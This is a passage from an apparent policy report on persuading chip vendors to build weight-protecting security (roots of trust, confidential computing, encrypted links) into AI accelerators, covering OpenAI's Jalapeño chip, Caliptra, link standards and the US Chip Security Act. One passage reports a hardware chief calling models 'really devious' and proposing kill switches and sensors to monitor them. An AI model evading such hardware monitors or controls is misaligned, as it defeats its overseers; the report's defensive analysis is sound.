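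Protection was less attractive when it slowed workloads heavily, and fixing the slowdown sometimes required another round of hardware. Graviton's tests, run before NVIDIA built anything, showed that the classifier's overhead was around three times as high without a decryption engine. NVIDIA put encryption engines into Hopper, but the CPU then became the bottleneck, and the fix had to wait for Blackwell and compatible CPUs. Slowdowns matter less to a buyer that can choose its work to suit the hardware. An AI lab that loads a model once and runs it for days loses little to slow transfers, so it could have used Hopper's protection earlier than a customer that constantly moves data.

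Lack of demand best explains why some vendors have not started. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety framework in May 2024 that listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level. As of the October 2025 workshop, TPUs did not have the feature. A Google representative there said more demand might get it onto the roadmap, elsiejang1 reports. DeepMind's interest was apparently not enough to get the feature added, even though its parent company designs the chip.

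Lead time may also explain the TPU case. Only 17 months passed between DeepMind's framework and the workshop, less than most of the features in the table took to reach a chip, so a TPU whose architects started work in 2024 might not have been on sale by then. But a firm plan would presumably have been on the roadmap already, and the representative's comment suggests that none was.

### Requests that left no record

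These three successes make requests look more effective than they are, because companies announce the features they ship and seldom mention those they turn down. They also involve Microsoft, Google and Apple, which are among the largest technology companies in the world.

Interviews with 25 people in the secure-hardware business provide some evidence about the missing cases. Between April and July 2021, researchers asked chip designers, companies that build complete systems, evaluators and users what led companies to adopt secure hardware and what stopped them, so the answers cover failures as well as successes.

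Small orders were one obstacle. An interviewee with experience of military purchasing said that an order his side considered big was tiny compared with the orders for mobile phones. Another recalled that Arm once licensed a chip with a protected environment only to customers who wanted millions, so anyone with a good idea but a small market could not get started. A leading AI lab buys far more chips than a military programme, but the same problem could arise if it wants SL5 features on only a few thousand of them.

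Several interviewees said they could not quantify the benefit. A buyer can calculate how much a security circuit adds to the price of a chip, but the cost of a theft that has not happened is much harder to estimate. One interviewee complained that purchasing staff looked only at the price. The researchers found that no single type of person made the decision. Boards often demanded better security in general, then left engineers to choose the technology and argue for it. A request can therefore fail inside the buyer's company before the vendor hears about it.

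All 25 interviewees mentioned regulation, standards or compliance as a reason for adopting secure hardware, and some thought it was the only one that mattered. One said that sales of dedicated security modules had followed the introduction of new rules. Others disagreed, pointing to companies that wanted to protect their reputation or intellectual property. Protecting intellectual property is closer to an AI lab's motive, because a lab has a valuable secret to protect whether or not a regulator requires it.

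The interviews also suggest that developers may not use a security feature even after it ships. One participant said many Arm chips contained protected environments that developers hardly used, partly because the programming interfaces were hard to understand. Others blamed a shortage of people with the right skills.

Most participants worked in Britain, and many had experience of cars or connected devices rather than data centres. They mainly discussed whether to adopt existing hardware, which is a smaller commitment than changing a vendor's next chip. They also tended to describe other companies' reluctance rather than their own. Their answers cannot be used to estimate how often requests to NVIDIA or AMD fail, but the participants did describe obstacles that the successful projects largely avoided. For instance, Microsoft could test the A100's protection in its own cloud and had customers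 ready to try it, so NVIDIA did not have to guess whether anyone would use it.

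## How much influence can one buyer have?

Adding a security feature to an accelerator takes chip area, power and engineering time, and may delay the release. The vendor recovers the cost only if the feature wins orders or lets it charge more. A lab's influence therefore depends on how much business the vendor would lose by refusing, which may be far less than the lab's total spending on chips.

### What a 1% slowdown costs

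Throughput, the amount of work a chip does in a given time, matters most to buyers who are short of electricity. Shan and colleagues report that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. They quote Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive: "If you have 1 gigawatt of power, then throughput per watt is revenue".

A pair of Jalapeño racks, one with 128 accelerators and the other with their hosts, needs roughly 160 kilowatts. A gigawatt could therefore run 6,250 pairs, or 800,000 accelerators, ignoring cooling. A security feature that cut their throughput by 1% would remove the equivalent of 8,000 accelerators. The operator could not simply buy 8,000 more, because they would need another 10 megawatts.

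Now suppose a merchant vendor expects to sell 800,000 accelerators of one generation in a year. It charges $30,000 for each, the price Baker and colleagues used for the H100, and makes a profit of $20,000. If the feature slows every chip by 1% and customers pay 1% less, the vendor loses $240 million. Designing and verifying the feature might cost another $60 million. The number of extra sales that would cover the cost is then:

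extra chips = (lost revenue + engineering cost + profit lost to delay) ÷ profit per chip

All these figures except the price are assumptions, but they show which kinds of request are expensive.

| Effect of the feature | Cost to the vendor | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slows only the chips whose owners switch it on | $60 million | 3,000 chips |
| Slows every chip by 1% | $300 million | 15,000 chips |
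| Slows every chip by 1% and delays the release by a month | $1.63 billion | About 82,000 chips |

A lab that wants 10,000 secure chips could justify the feature in the first row but not in the second. It should therefore ask for protection that other customers can leave switched off, provided the circuits take up little space. The third row pessimistically assumes that the vendor loses a whole month's sales, though many customers would wait. Even so, it shows why a vendor might refuse a late request that its engineers could carry out.

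The sales in the last column must be ones the vendor would not make without the feature. A lab that would buy 100,000 chips either way gives the vendor no reason to add it. When chips are in short supply, the vendor can sell all of them to other buyers, so the lab has to offer a higher price instead. Covering the $300 million cost in the second row would add $30,000 per chip for a buyer of 10,000 chips, doubling the price, but only $1,500 per chip, or 5%, for a buyer of 200,000.

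### Why vendors find security hard to justify

The difficulty of valuing security, which came up in the 2021 interviews, affects vendors too. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Tradeoffs*, a discussion among hardware specialists, Nicole Fern of the test-equipment company Keysight says that a chip designer can change a setting and see the area fall by 10%, but has no comparable measure of how much more secure a design has become.

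The US Defense Department has the same problem. McLellan (2018), in *ERI*, describes a hardware security workshop held by DARPA, the department's research agency. Linton Salmon, who ran one of its programmes, wanted designers to weigh security alongside power, performance and area, but said they could not decide how much of the other three to give up for security without a way to measure it. Another participant, Blake Roberts of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, said many people now called security their main concern but still faced pressure to spend less on it.

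Years later, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering that security would never have a true metric, because it depends on what a human attacker might notice that the designers missed. If he is right, the vendor can't calculate the value of a lab's request, so the lab has to supply a number itself, such as the size of the order it will place elsewhere if the vendor refuses.

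Customers in some industries already do something like this by requiring certification. Scott Best of Rambus, which sells security designs to chipmakers, says that defence companies will not talk to a supplier without certification under the current FIPS 140 standard. A few years ago his customers knew only that they needed protection against side-channel attacks, but now they ask for test reports on information leaks and deliberately induced faults. Best's employer profits from this demand, but the mechanism he describes is convincing because a vendor knows which sales it will lose without the certificate, even if it still doesn't know how much safer its chip is.

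Best describes the requirements of whole industries, though, and an AI lab is only one customer. A feature is much easier to sell if ordinary customers want it too. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of secure boot and confidential computing are already common because they improve cybersecurity in general. They divide the next step into two separate problems: developing carefully checked open-source designs for these features and for tamper protection, and getting those designs adopted in leading AI chips.

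The market for tamper protection may grow. Serge Leef, who works on chip design at Microsoft and previously worked at DARPA, argues that attacks on conventional single-die chips have become so difficult that only states can manage them. But newer packages place several dies on an interposer, a base layer whose wires are larger and easier to reach. Leef thinks this makes attacks affordable again for criminals seeking money. AI accelerators use this kind of package, so if he is right, ordinary cloud customers may start wanting some of the physical protection that SL5 needs.

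### The Defense Department's lost share

The best-known example of a buyer losing influence also comes from the DARPA workshop. According to McLellan, Ken Plaks of DARPA said that the Defense Department had once bought 40% of all semiconductors but now bought 1/250 (0.4%) and had correspondingly little influence. McLellan doesn't date the 40% figure. In the worked example above, a buyer with a 0.4% share would take 3,200 chips, barely enough to pay for a feature that doesn't slow other buyers down.

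A buyer's share of the whole semiconductor market is a crude measure of its influence over any one vendor. The military uses many field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture. FPGAs use more power and run more slowly than chips designed for one task, but they suit small orders. Jason Moore of Xilinx, which made FPGAs, told the workshop about defending its chips against ion-beam attacks, but said that all commercial chips were vulnerable because building in optical sensors would cost too much. The military's importance to suppliers like Xilinx had not been enough to get them to add that protection.

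The relevant measure of an AI lab's influence is its share of one vendor's sales of one generation of accelerators. Outsiders may struggle to estimate this share, because a lab that rents its chips does not appear among the vendor's customers. The vendor sells to the cloud operator, which decides whether to pass on the lab's security request and how hard to push for it. An operator that rents chips to several labs can combine their demand, but it may prefer a feature that all its tenants will use.

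The largest labs are in a much better position than the Defense Department was in 2018. TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, writes in *OpenAI Jalapeño: The Architectural Decisions Behind Its Inference Efficiency* that a partnership between OpenAI and NVIDIA may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. Actual purchases may be much smaller, but a customer on anything like this scale could easily absorb the costs in the table if it made security a condition of buying.

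### How a lab can use its spending

A lab can begin by asking for a confidential briefing on the vendor's roadmap. The lab would learn which chips can still be changed, but the vendor would not have to change them. The lab also needs people who can turn this information into a useful request. OpenAI, for example, advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* with at least ten years' experience. The role involved developing secure silicon with its own chip designers, foundries and testing facilities, and working with outside hardware vendors on designs that meet both security and performance needs.

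A lab has the most leverage before it signs a purchase commitment. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, according to Leodex's *OpenAI builds custom chips and software to reduce Nvidia dependency*. Once a vendor has a commitment of that size, it has little commercial reason to add anything the contract doesn't require. A lab that wants encrypted links in the third year of such a deal should therefore make the later deliveries conditional on that feature.

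Joint engineering gives a lab access to the people who make design decisions. OpenAI's work on AMD's GPU circuits is evidence of influence over efficiency, but not over security. Microsoft's work with NVIDIA on confidential computing is better evidence of influence over security.

To have a merchant vendor optimise a chip for its future models, a lab must reveal something about those models to a company that also supplies its competitors. A security request can reveal much less. The vendor may learn which attacks the lab considers likely, but it can encrypt links at 900 GB per second without knowing what data will cross them. In this respect, a merchant vendor can accommodate a lab's security needs more easily than its performance needs.

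Financial ties between a lab and its chip vendor can strengthen or weaken the lab's influence. TechInsights describes NVIDIA as guaranteeing OpenAI's investments under their partnership. A vendor with money at stake in a lab has a reason to protect the lab's most valuable asset, but the lab may then find it harder to switch vendors. A lab that owns shares in its vendor gains if the vendor does well, whether or not the next chip has a root of trust. Neither arrangement gets a security feature into the design unless the agreement specifies it.

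A vendor that refuses to add a security feature risks losing more sales if the buyer has a second supplier. Leodex reports that OpenAI has developed software to run its work on several manufacturers' chips, which makes switching easier. However, a threat to leave is credible only if another vendor offers the feature or will agree to build it. If every available accelerator still has to trust the CPU, the lab can't solve that problem by switching. It could instead offer a large future order to the first vendor to commit to removing that dependence.

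A lab can also threaten to build its own chip, but vendors have reason to doubt the threat. Shan and colleagues write that Meta's and Microsoft's accelerator programmes have not succeeded, despite running for much longer than OpenAI's. OpenAI has made the threat believable with its Jalapeño chip. Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño produces almost as much text per dollar as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, although OpenAI supplied Jalapeño's performance figures. TechInsights concludes that the chip gives OpenAI bargaining power with NVIDIA. OpenAI could use that power to seek lower prices, earlier deliveries or better security, but it may not be able to get all three.

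### OpenAI's own chip as a test

OpenAI is a good test of whether a developer that controls its chip will put security into it. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which OpenAI published in May 2024, called for verifiable GPUs and encrypted weights, and put trusted computing for accelerators first among six security measures. OpenAI wrote that unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians must not be able to access model weights. It described confidential computing on GPUs as a young technology whose success was "far from given", and called for investment in hardware and software to make it work for large models.

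OpenAI stated these aims at an almost ideal time, before its chip had an architecture. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) dates the architecture concept for Jalapeño to late 2024. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design itself, with some help from Broadcom, so it did not need to persuade an outside vendor to adopt its aims.

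In September 2025, OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, asked for another set of controls: kill switches in the systems that coordinate a cluster, on-chip sensors that detect unusual patterns of computation and memory use, and secure enclaves in both CPUs and accelerators. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* reports his argument that safety "has to be built into the hardware" because software safety measures assume that the underlying hardware is secure and that people can switch it off.

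Ho was mainly worried about the behaviour of the models themselves, which he called "really devious". Secure enclaves would also help protect the weights from theft, but the on-chip sensors could make theft easier if the host could read them, which is why NVIDIA's confidential mode switches off performance counters. A chip that needs both kinds of protection would have to send sensor readings only to a trusted processor, and its designers would need to plan for that from the start. Ho gave his talk about two months before Jalapeño's tape-out, so any new circuits he had in mind must either have been in the design already or have had to wait.

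Neither OpenAI's announcements of the finished chip nor ServeTheHome's slide-by-slide report of the team's Hot Chips talk mentions any security features. Companies often keep security designs private, and it would be surprising if a modern accelerator accepted firmware without checking its signature. But outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether Jalapeño has a root of trust, isolates its memory from the host or encrypts its links.

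The system's layout makes those links important. Shan and colleagues report that eight external cables run across the front of the racks to connect each tray of accelerators to its host. Copper cables connect the 128 accelerators in a rack through Broadcom switches, and optical links can extend the network to 2,048 accelerators in 16 racks. OpenAI plans to install Jalapeño in partners' data centres, where other companies' staff might be able to reach these cables.

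Encryption would conflict with the designers' efforts to rid the whole chip of small, fixed delays that slow down every answer. Encrypting a message and checking that nobody has altered it adds such a delay each time two chips communicate. The designers might be able to have the chip do other work during part of the delay, but they would still have to accept some loss of speed or use more silicon.

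Another performance decision probably helps security. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI runs a single very large fused kernel, nicknamed the "gigakernel", which loops on the accelerator to reduce the CPU's work. As with any fused kernel, the security benefit depends on the accelerator blocking other programs. The engineering samples can evidently run various other programs, since OpenAI's team showed the chip running the video game Doom.

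Even with its own chip, OpenAI depends on other companies for parts of the protection. According to OpenAI, Broadcom turns the design into silicon and provides the network, while Celestica supplies boards and racks. OpenAI can require a protected key store on the chip, but it needs Broadcom's switches to carry encrypted traffic and Celestica's boards to leave room for any external tamper sensors. OpenAI has more control over these companies than over NVIDIA because they work to its specification.

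OpenAI's published plans for the next two generations also concern performance. According to ServeTheHome, the second generation aims for more performance per watt and the third for fast answers at low cost. If Jalapeño does lack strong security features, the reasons are probably OpenAI's shortage of power, the rush to finish the chip and a wish to avoid risk in a first design. With a custom chip, OpenAI cannot blame a vendor's indifference. Its security team has to persuade colleagues who need the same silicon and can measure what they would lose.

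Even if Jalapeño had every feature called for in the SL5 standard, OpenAI would still need merchant vendors to build protections into their chips. Axios notes that OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training, which keeps the company highly dependent on NVIDIA and others. OpenAI plans to keep using NVIDIA's accelerators for both training and inference. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for it on the least protected chips. An automated AI research programme, the main use envisaged in the standard, would presumably train models as well as run them, so it could not rely on Jalapeño alone.

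Other labs cannot rely on OpenAI's chip either. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that OpenAI is keeping Jalapeño for itself for now, though it has not ruled out a wider release. A smaller lab would have to persuade a merchant vendor to add the features it wants, rent chips from a cloud company that designs its own, or pay for its own chip programme and spread the cost over far fewer chips.

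### What a late buyer can still get

Jalapeño also shows that a company that owns a chip's design can change important features after the architecture phase ends. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, when engineers stop altering the register-transfer level (RTL) description of the chip's circuits. The team started without a complete specification and repeatedly simulated real workloads, measured the results and revised the design.

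A security feature would fit less easily into that process. OpenAI could try a new arithmetic circuit and quickly see whether it was smaller or faster. With a new memory lock, engineers would have to test what happens when an attacker misuses it, and a good result in the simulator would not show that the lock is safe. The late changes at OpenAI and the circuits that NVIDIA's engineers added to Hopper make a late security request more plausible, but both cases involve insiders, and an outside buyer may not know that the freeze is approaching.

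In Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*, Ho says that his team also had no earlier code to build on. Shan and colleagues think this may have made changes easier because the team did not have to stay compatible with older software. NVIDIA does have older software to support, including drivers designed to control the GPU. A buyer that asks NVIDIA to exclude the CPU from its security design is therefore asking it to change that software as well as the chip.

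After the freeze, offering more money has little effect on that chip's circuits beyond what a new stepping can change, but it can still affect later chips. A security team that missed Jalapeño could probably still influence the third generation, which OpenAI described in August 2026 as only taking shape. An outside buyer with a large enough order can have a similar opportunity with a merchant vendor whose chip generations overlap. The standard's claim that influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively is therefore true of a particular chip but too strong for the vendor's whole roadmap.

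A buyer that arrives early can also lose its influence later. The Defense Department was a dominant customer long before AI labs existed, but it lost its influence as its share of purchases shrank. A lab that persuades a vendor to include a feature in one generation could lose it in the next if other customers' orders grow faster than the lab's, or if too few customers turn the feature on. The lab would be safer making the feature a condition of each new order, including orders for chips the vendor has only begun to plan.

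## What can shared standards and governments achieve?

A lab that requires a security feature in its own orders may have to pay for it alone and negotiate it again with every contract. In the previous section's example, a vendor spends $60 million on a feature that customers can leave switched off. That comes to $6,000 per chip if a lab buying 10,000 chips covers the full amount, but $75 if the vendor spreads it over all 800,000 chips it sells. Buyers can pool their demand by agreeing on a public specification that any of them can cite in a contract. The specification also remains in place after a contract ends, so a vendor that has met it once can offer the same feature to its next customer.

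### Caliptra, a root of trust for many vendors

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, in October 2022. They worked through the Open Compute Project, a group in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware. The founders include both buyers and sellers of accelerators, so the companies that wanted the feature negotiated directly with companies that could build it. Any chip designer can download the source code and build Caliptra into a chip.

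According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, version 2.1 of Caliptra contains a 32-bit processor with 96 KB of boot ROM and 512 KB of working memory. It also has circuits for encryption, hashing and digital signatures, and separate vaults for keys and for measurements of the code the chip has loaded. All this is tiny by the standards of an accelerator, so it should add little to the chip's area.

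When the chip powers up, Caliptra holds its own processor in reset and signals that it is ready for the values stored in the chip's fuses. The surrounding chip supplies them and sets a register when it has finished. Caliptra then starts its processor, which checks and measures the firmware. Caliptra can later update this firmware without restarting the accelerator, because the update resets only Caliptra's processor.

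If someone switches Caliptra to debug mode, the hardware immediately clears the device's secrets. The firmware then has to clear them again, in case a calculation already under way stored a new key after the first clearing. It may open the debugging port only after this second clearing.

A designer who adopts Caliptra still has to provide memory suited to the factory's process, a connection to the chip's internal bus, and a source of random numbers. Caliptra includes an optional random number generator, but the designer has to supply the physical noise that feeds it. The designer also decides whether to connect a pin that pauses the start-up for debugging. Mistakes in any of this can weaken a sound design. For example, noise that is too predictable could make keys easier to guess. A buyer who knows that a chip contains Caliptra therefore still needs evidence about the finished chip.

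The first version relied on each vendor's security controller for jobs such as loading firmware. Version 2.0 reduced this dependence by adding an optional subsystem that takes over more of these jobs, along with logic for programming the chip's unique secret and reading secret fuses. It also added ML-DSA, a signature method meant to resist quantum computers. Adding it early matters because the boot ROM's signature check cannot be changed once the chip is made. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to agree on keys, and support for managing the keys of encrypted storage drives.

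The project released version 1.0 in April 2024, 18 months after the announcement. A vendor that began initial design that month and kept to Jalapeño's schedule would have first deployed its chip 22 months later, in February 2026, which is 40 months after the announcement. A free, finished block saves design work but does not shorten manufacturing time.

It is harder to establish which accelerators contain Caliptra than which were designed late enough to include it. NVIDIA launched the H100 in the year the project was announced and unveiled Blackwell a month before version 1.0 was ready, so neither chip is likely to include the finished block. Rubin and Jalapeño taped out in late 2025, which left enough time to include it, but that does not mean their designers did. Companies can also back the project without committing to put Caliptra in every chip. A lab should ask its vendor which version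 a chip contains and which parts of the design the vendor changed.

Even a perfectly integrated Caliptra would meet only part of the SL5 list. It provides a root of trust and the basis for attestation, and it helps check firmware. It does not keep the host out of the accelerator's memory, encrypt traffic between accelerators at full speed or stop someone from probing the HBM. Vendors that share one design also share its flaws, so a fault in the boot ROM could appear in several vendors' chips at once. However, outsiders can inspect Caliptra's code before a vendor sends it to the factory, which they cannot do with NVIDIA's closed designs.

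### Standards for links

A root of trust is more useful if other devices have a standard way to query it. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), first published in 2019, provides one. The host or another party requests the accelerator's certificates and sends it a random number. The accelerator signs the number with its identity key, which proves that the response is fresh. It can also send signed measurements of its firmware, and the two sides can agree on keys for an encrypted session.

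PCIe, the usual link between a host and an accelerator, has had an encryption standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), since December 2020. IDE requires supporting circuits at both ends of the link, which can agree on keys through SPDM. It uses those keys to encrypt the packets crossing the link and detect any alteration.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), published in 2022, connects these parts to confidential computing. A protected virtual machine first has the accelerator lock its configuration. It then reads a report of the locked settings and, if it accepts them, sends the accelerator a command to start work. If the host later tries to change those settings, the accelerator enters an error state and must protect the virtual machine's data.

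These standards took a long time to become useful. NVIDIA announced Blackwell, which can encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, 39 months after IDE was published. Another 17 months later, NVIDIA's release notes still listed the slower bounce buffer.

TDISP also requires the owner of the weights to trust the CPU, which SL5 rules out, because it was written to extend a CPU's protected environment to another device. IDE does not remove this dependence, since the CPU decrypts the traffic at its end. SPDM is more flexible. In principle, a remote key server could query the accelerator directly and use the host only to pass on messages. A buyer that cites all three standards in a contract would get better protection against someone tapping the link, but could still have to trust the CPU.

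AMD, Google, Microsoft and others support UALink, a shared standard for links between accelerators and an alternative to NVIDIA's NVLink. Its first specification, published in April 2025, covers groups of up to 1,024 accelerators and includes a security layer, UALinkSec, for encrypting and authenticating the traffic between them. A common format is especially valuable because the accelerators and switches may come from different companies. But each vendor still decides whether to give its chips engines that can encrypt traffic at the link's full speed. If a chip's initial design began when the specification was published and followed Jalapeño's schedule, the chip would first be deployed in February 2027.

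### Requirements that bind nobody

Engineers can build a chip directly from an interconnect specification, but security guidance usually affects a design only when a contract or regulation requires it. The main documents differ in how directly they could influence chip design.

The SL5 standard has the most demanding requirements for accelerators. Its six features are specific enough for a buyer to raise with a vendor. Vendors don't have to comply, and the standard's authority comes mainly from the labs that might adopt it.

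NIST has far more influence over government purchasing, but its draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), recommends very little for the chip itself. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an accelerator does not clear its memory properly after a task, the next customer may be able to read what remains. They also cite research in which attackers reduced a model's accuracy by using Rowhammer on a GPU's memory, a technique that flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby ones. They recommend general remedies, including confidential computing and a hardware root of trust, but one of their examples of a root of trust is a TPM, which may sit on the motherboard and need not identify the accelerator.

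The draft does agree with the SL5 standard about timing. Guo and Tomlinson recommend building security into a data centre from the beginning because it costs less than adding it later. They also suggest limiting how fast data can flow in and out of some high-security data centres, much like the SL5 standard's Weight Enclave. They leave buildings, personnel and the wider supply chain to separate work.

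NIST intends the paper as groundwork for later security guidelines, so it matters more than its short list of recommendations suggests. The agency has already produced an overlay for high-performance computing (a selection of controls adapted to that use), and Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on it. The SL5 standard supplements the same catalogue of NIST controls, so its accelerator requirements could fit into a future overlay with little adaptation. The comment period closed on 25 September 2026, but it covered only the initial public draft.

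In early 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It contains 13 principles for those who develop and run them. Like NIST's draft, it applies to the system as a whole, so a lab could follow it without getting memory isolation or encrypted links from its chip vendor.

### What government purchasing can do

A government can turn such guidance into a condition of purchase. US federal agencies that protect sensitive data with cryptography must use modules validated under FIPS 140, which helps explain the demand for certification that Scott Best described. The Defense Department did something similar for a hardware feature in 2007, when it told its buyers that new computers should contain a TPM wherever one was available. Many business PCs already had one, so the rule encouraged vendors to supply an existing part more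 widely without requiring them to invent a new one.

The US National Security Agency gave vendors longer notice when it moved to quantum-resistant cryptography. In September 2022 it published the algorithms it wanted in national security systems, including the one that became ML-DSA. It expected vendors to support the new methods for signing software and firmware by 2025 and to use them exclusively by 2030. Caliptra later added ML-DSA in version 2.0. The agency may not have caused this change, since other customers also worry about quantum computers, but vendors had a definite target and enough time to build the algorithms into silicon.

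Other purchasing rules concern where a chip comes from. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a provision in the House defence bill that would stop the military from buying certain silicon carbide semiconductors made in China. Silicon carbide is a material common in power electronics. A rule like this can change a supply chain without adding security circuits to the chips.

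Governments also buy too few accelerators to dictate their design through purchasing alone. The Defense Department accounts for 0.4% of the semiconductor market, so if a requirement applied only to its orders, a vendor might make a special version or decline the business. A purchasing rule would have more effect if it cited a specification that cloud companies already wanted, because the vendor could then sell the same design to them and the government.

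### The US Chip Security Act

Export law reaches further, since it can cover every advanced chip a US company sells abroad. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March. By November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last lawmaker needed to approve it did so on 3 December. Both chambers still had to pass the combined bill, though Congress has passed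 a defence bill every year for half a century.

The final wording was not yet public, but Eastland's sources said the negotiators had made few changes. The deadlines in the table come from the version that Huizenga offered to the House in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The dates apply if the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
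| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement for exported chips | 1 year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement to use those stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

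The one-year deadline is shorter than even the most favourable count for Jalapeño, so it leaves no time for new circuits. Huizenga's text allows for this by specifying techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, and it does not direct the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. An exporter could comply through on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that still controls the chips, or signals exchanged with a server at a known location.

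The later assessments are more relevant to SL5. They would examine ways to prevent tampering with chips and unauthorised access to them, including how each method affects performance and what it would cost to defeat. The government could then require stronger mechanisms up to four years after enactment, which is long enough to design new silicon. It would also have to consider incentives for the whole industry to adopt them. But the purpose is still to enforce export rules, and the Act does not apply to chips inside the United States, so an American lab could not rely on it to get memory isolation or encrypted links in its own data centre.

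### Whether existing chips can comply

The signalling method shows how much today's chips can already do. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply containing its authenticated identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

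Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km away by fibre, because the signal has to travel both ways. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check depends on the chip's root of trust protecting its identity key, because someone who copied the key to a machine near the server could answer from there instead.

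Supporters of the bill say the technology is ready. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters that much of it was already built into NVIDIA's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on the H100. It also quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

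NVIDIA's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, disagreed in March 2026, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately that the company could comply. He admitted that they had put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

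NVIDIA's own actions are stronger evidence than Foster's recollection. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

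This largely settles whether existing chips can report their location when the owner cooperates, but not how well the system would work against a smuggler who disconnects or tampers with the chips. The trade associations wanted proof at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because nobody will deploy the system globally without a mandate. The bill partly avoids the problem by accepting audits, which do not depend on the chip.

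The episode is also a warning to labs negotiating over SL5 that an industry body may call a security request infeasible while engineers at one of its members consider it routine. A lab should therefore put its technical questions to the vendor's engineers and ask for written answers.

### The price of acting together

The standards described above took years to negotiate before anyone could implement them, and groups usually agree most easily on features that all their members already want. Every cloud company wants boot security because malicious firmware worries them all, but not all of them want protection against a state that can open the chip package. A lab that waits for consensus on features only some members want could miss the 2028/2029 target even if the group eventually agrees. It would do better to use shared standards for the common features and negotiate the rest separately.

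Competition law also limits what buyers can do together. Publishing a technical requirement that any company can read and any vendor can meet is usually much safer than agreeing on prices, dividing up orders or jointly refusing to buy from a vendor. The European Commission's guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to cause concern if the participants together hold no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the markets where they sell. The largest AI and cloud companies would easily exceed that share of accelerator purchases. Exceeding it would not in itself make a joint purchase illegal, but regulators might look closely at the effects. They would have less to object to in an open standards body with published rules, provided that members do not share their order volumes and prices.

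A government may also want controls that the buyer does not. Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Act would locate diverted chips without disabling them. But Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. The root of trust that protects a lab's weights could enforce such a licence against the lab. Anyone who controlled the licensing system, including an attacker who broke into it, could then stop the lab's work.

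Regular contact with a licensing server would be a particular problem for a lab at SL5, which is supposed to keep its most sensitive systems isolated. Even a small outgoing message could carry an encryption key. Audits don't require that connection, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents them as an option for offline installations. A lab that backs a shared root of trust should therefore insist that the chip can run without contacting any outside server. Before the design is fixed, the lab should also settle who may sign the chip's firmware.

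## How is a security requirement written so that it can be built and tested?

"Protect the weights" is too vague a requirement for a chip designer to build. The designer has to know which data to protect, against whom, and how much the protection may slow the chip. The buyer needs a way to test whether the finished chip meets the requirement. A vague request also lets the vendor satisfy the wording without providing the protection the buyer wanted. For example, a chip that encrypts its link to the host protects the weights in a sense, even if the host holds the key and can decrypt them.

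### From a wish to a contract

Under SA-4, the control on acquisitions, a purchase contract should include the security functions, the strength of each mechanism, the evidence and documentation the developer must supply, and the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions under which the buyer takes delivery. Thiergart and colleagues give their six hardware features as the security functions and name three things to test before acceptance. They leave most of the other details to the buyer.

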